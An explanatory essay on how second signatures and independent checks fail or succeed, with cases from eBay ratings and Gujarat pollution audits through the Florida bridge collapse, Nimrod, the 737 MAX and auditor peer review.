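The auctions worked the same way in all three versions, so the experiment can isolate the effect of each rating system as a whole. It is less clear which feature of the detailed rating helped, because that rating was both hidden from the seller and had five points instead of three. A statistical analysis suggests that both features made the ratings more informative, but no group of markets tested them separately. Buyers also could not cheat in this experiment, so it cannot show how well either reform works when both buyers and sellers can cheat.

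eBay introduced the detailed rating in spring 2007. It published only a seller's average, and only after at least ten ratings, so sellers could not tell who had marked them down. This did not end retaliation, because the old ratings continued alongside it. When buyers gave the lowest detailed rating and an open negative one, sellers retaliated with a negative rating 46.8% of the time. When buyers gave the lowest detailed rating but a positive open one, sellers did so only 0.4% of the time. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating hid their complaint in this way. Buyers chose for themselves which ratings to leave, so this comparison is not an experiment, but other differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

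A second signer cannot hide a refusal as easily, because the first signer will notice that the decision has not taken effect. An organisation can still hide who refused by sending each submission to several reviewers and reporting a single verdict. This takes more reading time, and it works only if the first signer cannot guess who objected.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about who should choose and pay a checker comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

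The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But it considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. In the model's terms, L was large but d was tiny. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

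Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
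- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied the fee to how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks, paying 35,000 rupees to the least accurate quarter of auditors and 52,500 to the most accurate half.

The colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old arrangement, where the auditors did not expect a re-check. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

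The reforms cut that rate by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting remained, as 39% of auditors' particle readings at the reformed plants still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks. But the plants also polluted less, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. They had good reason to respond, because the board acted on violations when it had evidence. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

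Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully for plants in the reformed one. So the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the reformed system. The result also suggests that conscience was not enough to keep these firms honest under the old system, although different teams within a firm may have done the two sets of audits.

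The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the reformed plants received all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get more business. If auditors were assigned but their fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements, they would still have a reason to invent the results.

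Higher pay alone was probably not enough to stop auditors from inventing figures. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about immediate profit would have earned more by continuing to invent figures, unless re-checks or the fear of losing future work made that too risky. They also found non-experimental evidence suggesting that paying for accuracy improved reports further in the second year.

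Random assignment would probably help less among colleagues who sign for each other. The factories in Gujarat never audited their auditors, whereas two doctors or engineers on the same rota may soon swap roles. A rota can still weaken the exchange of favours. If each signer in the illustration has a one-in-three chance of drawing any given colleague, the expected value of the lost favours falls from 380 to about 127, and reading carries a slightly smaller expected loss than signing unread (11.8 against 12). This works only if the other colleagues don't hear about the refusal and take sides. Paying the signers centrally would not solve the problem if they exchange signatures rather than money.

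### Planted errors

Re-checks worked well in Gujarat partly because there were so many violations to find. About 44% of the colleges' readings at plants under the old arrangement exceeded the limit. Where defects are rare, a signer who never reads will usually pass a re-check. If 1% of submissions are defective and an organisation re-checks one in five, it will catch someone who signs everything unread only once in 500 submissions on average. In the illustration, the organisation would have to add a penalty of more than 1,150 for each failure it catches to make reading worthwhile for the signer.

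An organisation could instead plant errors. Suppose it adds one submission with a deliberate mistake for every 100 real ones, and reveals the mistake afterwards so that the signer doesn't lose any favours by catching it. A penalty of just over 290 for missing it would then be enough to make reading worthwhile. The penalty can be smaller because the organisation finds out every time a signer misses a planted error.

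Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind by Rahman (2012), in which an employer randomly changes what a monitor should find and sees whether the monitor reports it. They thought re-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution already varies unpredictably. Airport security routinely uses planted errors. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that the image was a test.

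Planted errors are useful even when there is no penalty for missing them, because they measure a signer's miss rate. That rate can show whether a signer who refuses almost nothing is receiving sound submissions or not reading them. It also helps estimate how many real submissions are defective. If a signer catches half of the planted errors and refuses 0.5% of real submissions, all of them defective, then about 1% of real submissions are probably defective, assuming planted and real errors are equally hard to spot.

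Estimating a signer's miss rate takes more planted errors than one might expect. If a signer misses six out of 20, the best estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. A signer who catches all of 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Pooling results across a department gives a better estimate sooner, but it may hide one person who never reads.

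An organisation that plants errors after the first signature measures how often the second signer misses errors in general. To measure how often the second signer misses the harder errors that get past the first, it has to plant errors before the first signer sees the submission and count how many get past each signer and how many get past both. These counts would also let it estimate how dependent the two reviews are, but this method takes far more planted errors, because only the ones the first signer misses show how well the second signer catches those harder errors.

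Testing signers with planted errors also has practical limits. Someone must stop the error before it takes effect, which is easier with a payment request than with a syringe on a busy ward. Signers who can recognise a test will read carefully only when they see one, and a first signer who knows about the test may warn a friend. Tests that contain only arithmetic slips will not show whether a signer would notice a forged invoice. To test how a signer treats a close colleague, the error has to arrive under that colleague's name rather than anonymously, so that the signer expects to lose the usual favours by refusing.

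## Sign-offs paid for by the party being checked: aircraft and bridges

Engineering firms and airlines often pay for the second signature on their own work, much as the factories in Gujarat paid for their audits. After some of the worst failures, official investigators have worked out what the second signer was asked to examine and what they actually examined.

### The Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018 a partly built footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a road open to traffic, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had made calculation errors and put far too little steel in the joint where two concrete members met the deck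 at the north end.

Another firm, Louis Berger, had certified the design. Florida's transportation department required an independent peer review because the bridge was of an unusual type. Under the department's manual, the reviewing firm could have no other involvement in the project and had to verify the design with different programs and processes from the designer's, rather than just recheck the designer's calculations. The companies building the bridge had to pay for the review.

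FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review and had not budgeted for an outside reviewer. When the department insisted on a separate firm in June 2016, FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger bid $110,000, which included analysing the joints, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. On 10 August Louis Berger warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean less effort. The next day it accepted $61,000 for the same work and cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven. The construction contractor, MCM, agreed to cover the fee.

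Louis Berger's engineer then modelled the finished bridge as a single structure, using different software from FIGG's. But the engineer did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction, although state and national design rules required checking the stages. The bridge failed at a joint during construction, when only its main span was in place.

In its signed letters, Louis Berger certified without qualification that independent review had verified the plans and that the plans met state and federal requirements. Anyone who relied on the letters would have assumed the firm had checked everything the rules required.

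The engineer told investigators that the designer had not agreed to the time and money needed to analyse the joints. This explanation favours the firm whose review failed, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had narrowed the scope of the contract. Even a full fee might not have secured an adequate review. To review complex concrete bridges, a firm needed at least three engineers with five years' experience of designing them, and the department had turned down Louis Berger's application in 2013 because its engineers lacked that experience.

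Nobody noticed, because the department's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified. Louis Berger told FIGG that the listing was correct, and FIGG did not ask for the official letter that would have settled the matter. The department could have checked its own records. It also let FIGG and MCM submit the nearly complete plans for the main structure without the reviewer's comments, and so missed a chance to ask who the reviewer was and what they had found.

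The organisations above the designer also relied on one another. The NTSB notes in a later filing that the state had delegated oversight of the project to the university. The university maintained that it had relied on the professionals to tell it about safety concerns, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB: Oversight Could Have Prevented Miami Bridge Collapse* (2019).

A second signature on a design also does not cover later work on the structure. Cracks appeared around the joint about three weeks before the collapse and grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers often accept. FIGG decided to retighten the steel rods inside the cracked member. This step was not in the certified plans, and FIGG did not have it independently reviewed. The bridge fell just after the crew tightened the rods.

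The NTSB named FIGG's errors as the probable cause of the collapse and Louis Berger's inadequate review as a contributing factor. It recommended that Florida require reviewers to verify the forces at every joint of such bridges and to prove they are qualified before they certify a design. Those changes address the scope of the review and the reviewer's competence, but a designer could still choose the reviewer and bargain over the fee.

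### The Nimrod safety case

A reviewer can fail just as badly when the client is the organisation that the review is meant to protect. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because it started in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and Safety Cases*).

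Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The executive summary, reprinted by the training company Parallel Project Training as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, traces the accident to design flaws introduced between about 1969 and 1989. Fuel most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct.

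The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to find these flaws between 2001 and 2005, when it had a safety case drawn up for the Nimrod. A safety case is a document that identifies the hazards that could destroy an aircraft, assesses them and shows how to control them. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had introduced the flaws, did the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

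BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hot duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job properly. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no searching questions, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. QinetiQ's task manager either signed off the reports unread or approved someone else doing so, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*.

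BAE's misleading account only partly excuses the independent adviser, whose job was to check whether such accounts were true. Reading the reports would probably have shown the adviser how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read them carefully either, and later classed the risk from the duct as tolerable.

It is less clear what QinetiQ was supposed to examine. Haddon-Cave criticised the company for never clarifying its role, and the project team for failing to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. The Independent reported that he thought QinetiQ should have acted as the ministry's independent "conscience". An adviser who only attends meetings can sign the same form as an auditor who tests the evidence. Because the role was undefined, the project team could treat QinetiQ's signature as if it recorded an audit that nobody had carried out.

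The ministry paid QinetiQ, so QinetiQ had no obvious financial reason to please BAE. But it had close ties to the ministry. Its predecessor was a government agency whose job included giving the ministry independent advice on equipment, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*. The government split the agency in 2001 and part-privatised the half that became QinetiQ. The Register (2007) quotes the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, as finding that the ministry still provided about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, mostly through contracts awarded without competition.

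A company in that position might hesitate to delay a project its main customer wanted finished. But it also had a strong reason to protect its reputation with that customer, and Haddon-Cave does not name the fee as a cause in his summary. He puts more weight on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Someone who believed that would see little point in reading hundreds of hazard assessments, regardless of who was paying for the review.

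Cuts at the ministry made matters worse. The organisation that supported its aircraft had to reduce its costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, UKMAMS OBA's copy of the inquiry's chapter on the period, describes how safety stopped being the top priority. The project team gave a relatively junior person the job of managing the safety case and, in Haddon-Cave's phrase, "outsourced its thinking". The team relied on BAE and QinetiQ, while QinetiQ relied on BAE. For the duct, the ministry therefore had little more than BAE's unfinished work, even though three organisations had taken part.

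The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave in *Nimrod Review* (2009). They included bringing safety cases back in-house and creating an independent airworthiness authority. That body, the Military Aviation Authority, began work in April 2010, and UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) describes its certification process as independent assurance that an aircraft is fit for its purpose. QinetiQ suspended two employees and added a reporting line to all its airworthiness advisory projects, according to a company statement copied in *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*. The extra reporting line is another sign-off, and it will catch an unread report only if someone further up asks what the adviser looked at.

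### An inspector who was also the teacher

On 8 January 2003, Air Midwest flight 5481, a small Beechcraft airliner, crashed just after taking off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. Unlike QinetiQ, which signed without looking at the evidence, the inspector who approved the last repair to the plane had it in front of them.

Two nights earlier, at a maintenance station in Huntington, West Virginia, a mechanic had wrongly adjusted the cables that move the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. This left the elevators with only about half their normal nose-down travel. The plane was also too heavy at the back. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) attributes the crash to the two faults together, because neither alone would have made the plane uncontrollable.

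Elevator work required a duplicate inspection, and American rules barred anyone from inspecting their own work. The inspector at Huntington had not done the work, but was giving on-the-job training to the mechanic who did. The mechanic was adjusting the aircraft's elevator cables for the first time, according to the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine. The inspector was also training another mechanic and saw little of the adjustment.

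The mechanic skipped nine steps that applied to the job. One was to calibrate the flight data recorder, which involved setting the elevators at 14 degrees nose-down. The elevators could reach only about seven degrees, so this step would probably have exposed the mistake. The inspector knew the mechanic was following only part of the procedure, but believed the manufacturer did not intend mechanics to do all of it just to adjust the cables. The inspector also thought the plane had no recorder, although the unit was in plain view in the forward cargo compartment.

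After the adjustment, the inspector moved the elevators by hand, judged that they travelled far enough and stamped the form. The airline took the stamp to mean that a second qualified person had found the work correct, but both people had the same mistaken view of which steps mattered. Teaching makes such shared mistakes more likely, because a pupil tends to learn the teacher's misunderstandings along with the method. A teacher who then inspects the pupil's work is also partly judging their own teaching.

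Air Midwest paid for both the work and the inspection through one contractor, Raytheon Aerospace, which supplied the inspectors and the site manager and hired the mechanics through a third company. The only Air Midwest employee at Huntington normally worked the day shift, so he was seldom there for the work or the inspections. Responsibility for inspection quality passed through two Raytheon Aerospace managers, in Florida and Mississippi, before it reached the airline's own director in Kansas. The NTSB faulted the airline for this weak oversight but did not suggest that anyone had pressed the inspector to pass the plane.

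The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, investigated the inspector and found no violation. The rules prohibited people from inspecting their own work but did not explicitly prohibit them from inspecting a trainee's. Carbone's slides on the accident quote another rule, which requires people who both inspect and maintain aircraft to keep the two functions separate, but it does not mention training either. The NTSB asked the FAA to ban inspectors from checking any job in which they had trained the mechanic.

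A different inspector might still have missed the fault. The original inspector said that mechanics had also skipped steps in past cable adjustments, so a colleague from the same station could easily have thought the omission normal. The NTSB's other proposal, a complete test of the controls after the work, would have been a stronger safeguard. In this test, one mechanic moves the control wheel all the way forward and then all the way back while another, at the tail, measures how far the elevators move. The measurement would have shown 7 degrees instead of 14, whatever the mechanics believed about the procedure. The manufacturer added such a test to its manual within five weeks of the crash.

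### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety rules, and a government regulator has to agree. In the United States, the manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking behind this second signature, and the regulator, the FAA, authorises them to act on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role around the time of the 737 MAX accidents, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

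The two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a single faulty sensor set off a system called MCAS, which repeatedly moved the tail to push the nose down as the pilots tried to recover. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Its engineers first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail much further.

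The FAA did not examine the final version of MCAS as a whole. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the changes to MCAS. The airlines that bought the plane and the pilots who flew it took the certificate to mean that the FAA had judged the whole design safe.

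Delegation explains only part of what went wrong with the MAX. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. Even if the FAA had delegated less, it would still have depended on Boeing to say what had changed. But it had fewer chances to discover the truth because so few of its own engineers were working through the details.

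Boeing paid the employees who signed for the FAA, and their careers depended on its managers. A congressional committee that investigated the MAX published results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS, but it suggests that refusing to sign had negative consequences for many of the people the FAA relied on.

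Even so, there is a strong case for delegation. Manufacturers' engineers know their own systems best, and a regulator would struggle to hire and keep specialists in all of them. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines went from early 2009 to 2018 without a passenger dying in a crash, while manufacturers' staff did much of the certification work. That record does not prove that delegation made flying safer, but it suggests that sign-offs by manufacturers' employees can be useful.

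The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly concluded that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays sufficiently engaged, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Delegation saves the most effort on routine findings, such as whether a familiar type of seat meets a familiar standard. It is dangerous when something new looks routine, and the FAA was relying largely on Boeing's descriptions to tell which features were new.

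Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a large manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf. It may not delegate certain critical safety assessments to manufacturers until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and supervisors who interfere with the authorised employees face penalties.

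An expert panel required by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that reduced the opportunities for interference, but that even after the reforms managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through their salaries and the order of layoffs.

The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegation for three years, and from late September it let the company issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The certificates confirm that a finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so the checks for them would not have revealed the problem with MCAS. If FAA inspectors keep finding defects in their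 weeks that Boeing's do not find in theirs, the FAA will have evidence that the company's staff are checking less carefully.

### When one regulator relies on another

An airliner needs approval wherever airlines register it, and most authorities do not repeat the original regulator's work. Under an agreement between the United States and the European Union, for example, each side accepts many of the other's findings and focuses its own review on selected parts of the design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the MAX this way. It had not examined MCAS in depth, because the material it received did not describe the system as critical.

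By the time of the first crash, authorities around the world had approved the MAX. Most of them relied on the FAA's judgement of MCAS, which in turn relied on Boeing's, so there were fewer independent reviews of MCAS than approvals of the aircraft.

The other authorities could still refuse, and after the second crash they did. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, a day before the FAA. EASA then reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA, with some conditions of its own. For instance, it let pilots disconnect a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency, and got Boeing to agree to develop an additional source of the sensor data that had wrongly triggered MCAS. Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, said the agency would do more independent reviews of American designs in future.

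Few people in the industry want every aviation authority to review each aircraft in full. Dozens of countries would ask a manufacturer for the same tests, and many of them have too few engineers to judge the results. The reviews would also be less independent than they appear, since each authority would start from the same company's documents. EASA's review of the 737 MAX suggests that a second regulator would do better to pick the features that are new or could cause a crash and analyse those from the original data.

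Mutual recognition brings back the risk of retaliation, which was absent from the Florida bridge and Nimrod cases. Airbus needs American approval to sell its planes in the United States, and Boeing needs European approval to sell in Europe, so a regulator that refuses a foreign aircraft may prompt the other side to refuse aircraft from its own country's manufacturers. The agreement between the two sides does not allow trade disputes to decide safety findings, but governments can still threaten to retaliate. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to withdraw American certification from Canadian-built aircraft, complaining that Canada had refused to certify several jets made by Gulfstream, an American company. Canada's regulator then had to finish its review knowing that a technical objection to the Gulfstreams could ground planes made by Bombardier, a Canadian company.

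## Rival firms that review each other: accounting and nuclear power

Aviation regulators who rely on one another's work can still refuse to certify an aircraft. In two American industries, companies have reviewed one another without the power to block anything. Auditors of listed companies did so for 25 years, until Congress replaced their system in 2002, and operators of nuclear power plants still do. Neither review is strictly a second signature, because an audit firm or a reactor could keep operating after a bad one. But both systems ran long enough to show how candid companies are about the faults of others in their trade.

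### Auditors reviewing auditors

In the 1970s several American companies turned out to have published false accounts or paid bribes, and Congress held hearings on whether to regulate their auditors directly. The profession's own association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 with a voluntary system. Member firms that audited listed companies agreed to a review by other accountants every three years. The firms' dues funded an outside panel, the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the reviews. By 2001 the system had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies, according to the Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

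The firm under review chose its reviewer. It could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, go to an association of accounting firms, or hire another firm. For *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. Another firm carried out 914 of them, and a team appointed by the AICPA carried out only 14.

The AICPA feared collusion, so it prohibited any two firms from reviewing each other. Hilary and Lennox found no breaches. The rule was stricter than the one the Hyde doctors had, but it left the largest firms reviewing one another in a small circle. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reviewed KPMG in 1999, and KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young two years later. A firm that reviewed another severely did not have to fear a severe review from it in return, but it might have feared that reviewers would stop being lenient in general, including towards itself.

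Reviewers mainly examined a firm's quality control system, including its training, choice of clients and safeguards against conflicts of interest. They interviewed staff and read the working papers for a sample of audits, but did not directly test whether the firm's audit work was sound. The rules also normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so they left out some of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

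The AICPA published the opinions. A reviewer who found significant weaknesses could list them and still give a favourable, or "unmodified", opinion. Serious weaknesses called for a "modified" opinion and very serious ones for an "adverse" opinion. Of the 1,001 opinions, 453 were entirely clean, 507 were favourable but listed weaknesses, 34 were modified and seven were adverse. Reviewers were willing to criticise most firms publicly, but they rarely called a weakness serious. In one of the adverse cases, five of the six audits the reviewers sampled were substandard.

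The largest firms seem never to have received an adverse opinion. Ernst & Young gave a modified opinion to McGladrey & Pullen, a national firm in the tier below, in the 2001–02 review year. When Ernst & Young later gave Deloitte a "pass with deficiency", roughly the modern equivalent of a modified opinion, the trade website Going Concern described it as the first ever for one of the four largest firms.

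Large firms may have had better systems. But the five largest often found major flaws in one another's audits and then gave one another high marks in public, according to exhibits in a draft study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. The finance magazine *CFO* reported this, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story. One exhibit was a letter in which the SEC's chief accountant criticized PwC's 1999 review of KPMG in detail. An SEC spokeswoman cited by CNN (2002) said the study "just petered out" after a new chairman took over.

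Reviews of smaller firms could have consequences. Between 1978 and mid-2001, the committee in charge ordered outside oversight of a firm's internal monitoring 476 times. It also required a firm to hire a consultant 137 times, for example to check accounts before they were signed off. In December 2001, a disciplinary panel voted to expel a firm that had received an adverse opinion and then failed to take the steps it had agreed to.

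### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

In autumn 2001, Deloitte & Touche was finishing its review of Arthur Andersen, another of the five largest firms. Less than a week before the closing meeting, Andersen's client Enron, an energy trader, announced that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years, and lawsuits against Andersen followed.

Deloitte extended its review to a sample of audits at Andersen's Houston office, which had led the work on Enron but was not in Deloitte's original selection. It also examined Andersen's guidance and training on the subjects behind the corrections, such as deals with related parties and the special-purpose companies that Enron had used to keep debts off its books. Deloitte did not examine the Enron audits, because they were now the subject of lawsuits.

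Deloitte's review of Andersen ended at the end of 2001 with a favourable opinion. Andersen publicised it as the most extensive review in its history, covering 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had also done the previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems. This time, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002), it criticised the documentation of some procedures, communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which clients' managers vouch for their accounts.

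The Public Oversight Board spent about 700 hours supervising the review. Its staff read Deloitte's papers, visited most of the same offices, and agreed with the favourable opinion. The board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been an Andersen partner until 1981, though nothing suggests that this affected the outcome. A more direct weakness was that the review did not cover the Enron audits, so the staff's agreement added no evidence about the audits that most concerned investors.

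In January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded documents about Enron, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. Deloitte's favourable opinion was not strictly false, because the peer-review rules had always stated that such an opinion gave no assurance about any individual audit. But as with the certificate for the Florida bridge, people who relied on the opinion could easily think it covered much more than the reviewer had examined.

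By then the Public Oversight Board had decided to close. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant had asked it to investigate whether auditors were following the rules on independence from their clients, and the board agreed. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an inquiry at PwC had found more than 8,000 violations. That May, the AICPA's section for listed-company auditors refused to pay for the board's investigation. The largest firms then agreed to narrower reviews, but 21 months later these had not taken place. The last of the board's reasons for closing was an SEC plan for a new regulator, which the SEC and the profession had drawn up in talks from which the board was excluded.

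In its last report, the board acknowledged that many people summed up peer review as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". An expert panel had recommended that reviewers treat the board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client, but the AICPA committee in charge of the programme rejected the idea.

### What the opinions were worth

Hilary and Lennox tested whether the opinions were informative by counting the listed clients each firm gained and lost in the following year. Client numbers rose by an average of 3.5% at firms with clean opinions and fell by 6.8% at firms with modified or adverse ones. Of the 41 firms in the latter group, 12 had a net loss of clients and two had a net gain.

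The opinions did not predict which firms would gain or lose clients in the year before publication, and clients reacted only to weaknesses that they probably could not have seen for themselves. Both findings suggest that clients were responding to the opinions rather than leaving firms already known to be poor. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have audited a company that the SEC had cited for misleading accounts, but this evidence is weaker because the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate.

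The study is good evidence that reviewers could tell better firms from worse ones, but it is much less informative about the firms at the centre of the scandals. The typical firm in the sample had 25 staff and one listed client. Only seven of the 1,001 were national firms, and Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen because the Enron scandal would have distorted the figures.

Hilary and Lennox also found that firms received worse opinions from rivals, meaning reviewers within 50 miles or fellow national firms, than from reviewers that did not compete with them. A rival might exaggerate faults to win clients, but none of the reviewed firms complained of unfairness in their published replies, so Hilary and Lennox infer that the faults were real. However, firms may have settled their objections before the reports were final. The Public Oversight Board noted that some reviewers discussed draft reports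 with the reviewed firm before showing them to the Board's staff.

Firms that reviewed others also received better opinions, even after Hilary and Lennox allowed for firm size. They may have been better firms. They may also have benefited from professional courtesy that a ban on direct swaps would not prevent, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

Firms could also influence the result by choosing their reviewer. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) compared each firm's reviewer with the previous one in 907 cases. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms changed reviewers (69%), compared with 283 of 881 after a favourable opinion (32%). The difference is too large to be chance, though some reviewers may have declined to return. There was only weak evidence that changing reviewers produced better opinions. Even so, a reviewer who gave a bad opinion was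 much more likely to lose the next job, a penalty for refusing similar to the one the cremation fee created on a smaller scale.

### Inspection by a public board

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of July 2002 ended peer review as the main check on listed companies' auditors, though it continued for other audits. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose members the SEC appoints. The PCAOB employs its own inspectors and is funded by fees on listed companies, so auditors can neither choose their inspectors nor withhold its funding. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years.

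The PCAOB apparently valued the old peer review opinions enough to start with the firms that peers had marked down. Of the already peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12% had a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in the next two years. Its inspectors found more weaknesses at firms with worse peer reviews. This supports the conclusion that peers could identify poor firms, although the inspectors probably knew what the peers had found.

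Lennox and Pittman found that clients learned less from the new inspections than from peer reviews. Across 545 PCAOB reports, the number of faults reported did not predict whether a firm would gain or lose clients. Lennox and Pittman attribute this to missing information. Peer reviewers had published an overall opinion and any weaknesses in quality control, but the PCAOB gives no overall grade, and by law its criticisms of quality control stay secret if the firm deals with them within a year. The PCAOB published its criticisms of Deloitte in 2011 because it considered that the firm had not dealt with them in that time. Inspectors had found that Deloitte's auditors relied too much on what clients' managers told them, according to Posner's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*.

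One of the better tests of whether inspections improve audits, Lamoreaux (2016), compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors subject to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so other differences may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that the prospect of a public inspection makes auditors more careful.

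It has not made their work reliably good. In July 2023 the PCAOB called the level of faults it was finding "completely unacceptable", as Shin (2023) reports in *22 years after the $63 billion Enron collapse*. About 40% of the audits inspected in 2022 had at least one serious deficiency. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so this figure can't be applied to all audits.

Employing independent inspectors did not remove every tie between inspectors and audit firms either. KPMG hired several people from the PCAOB, and between 2015 and 2017 it obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Some of its staff revised the papers for those audits before the inspections. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. One of the inspectors who leaked the lists was hoping for a job at KPMG, although none of them needed favours from a rival firm.

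The PCAOB's future has been in doubt. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members. The PCAOB was still inspecting auditors in early 2026, on a smaller budget.

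### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but the staff at Three Mile Island never received a clear warning about the incident.

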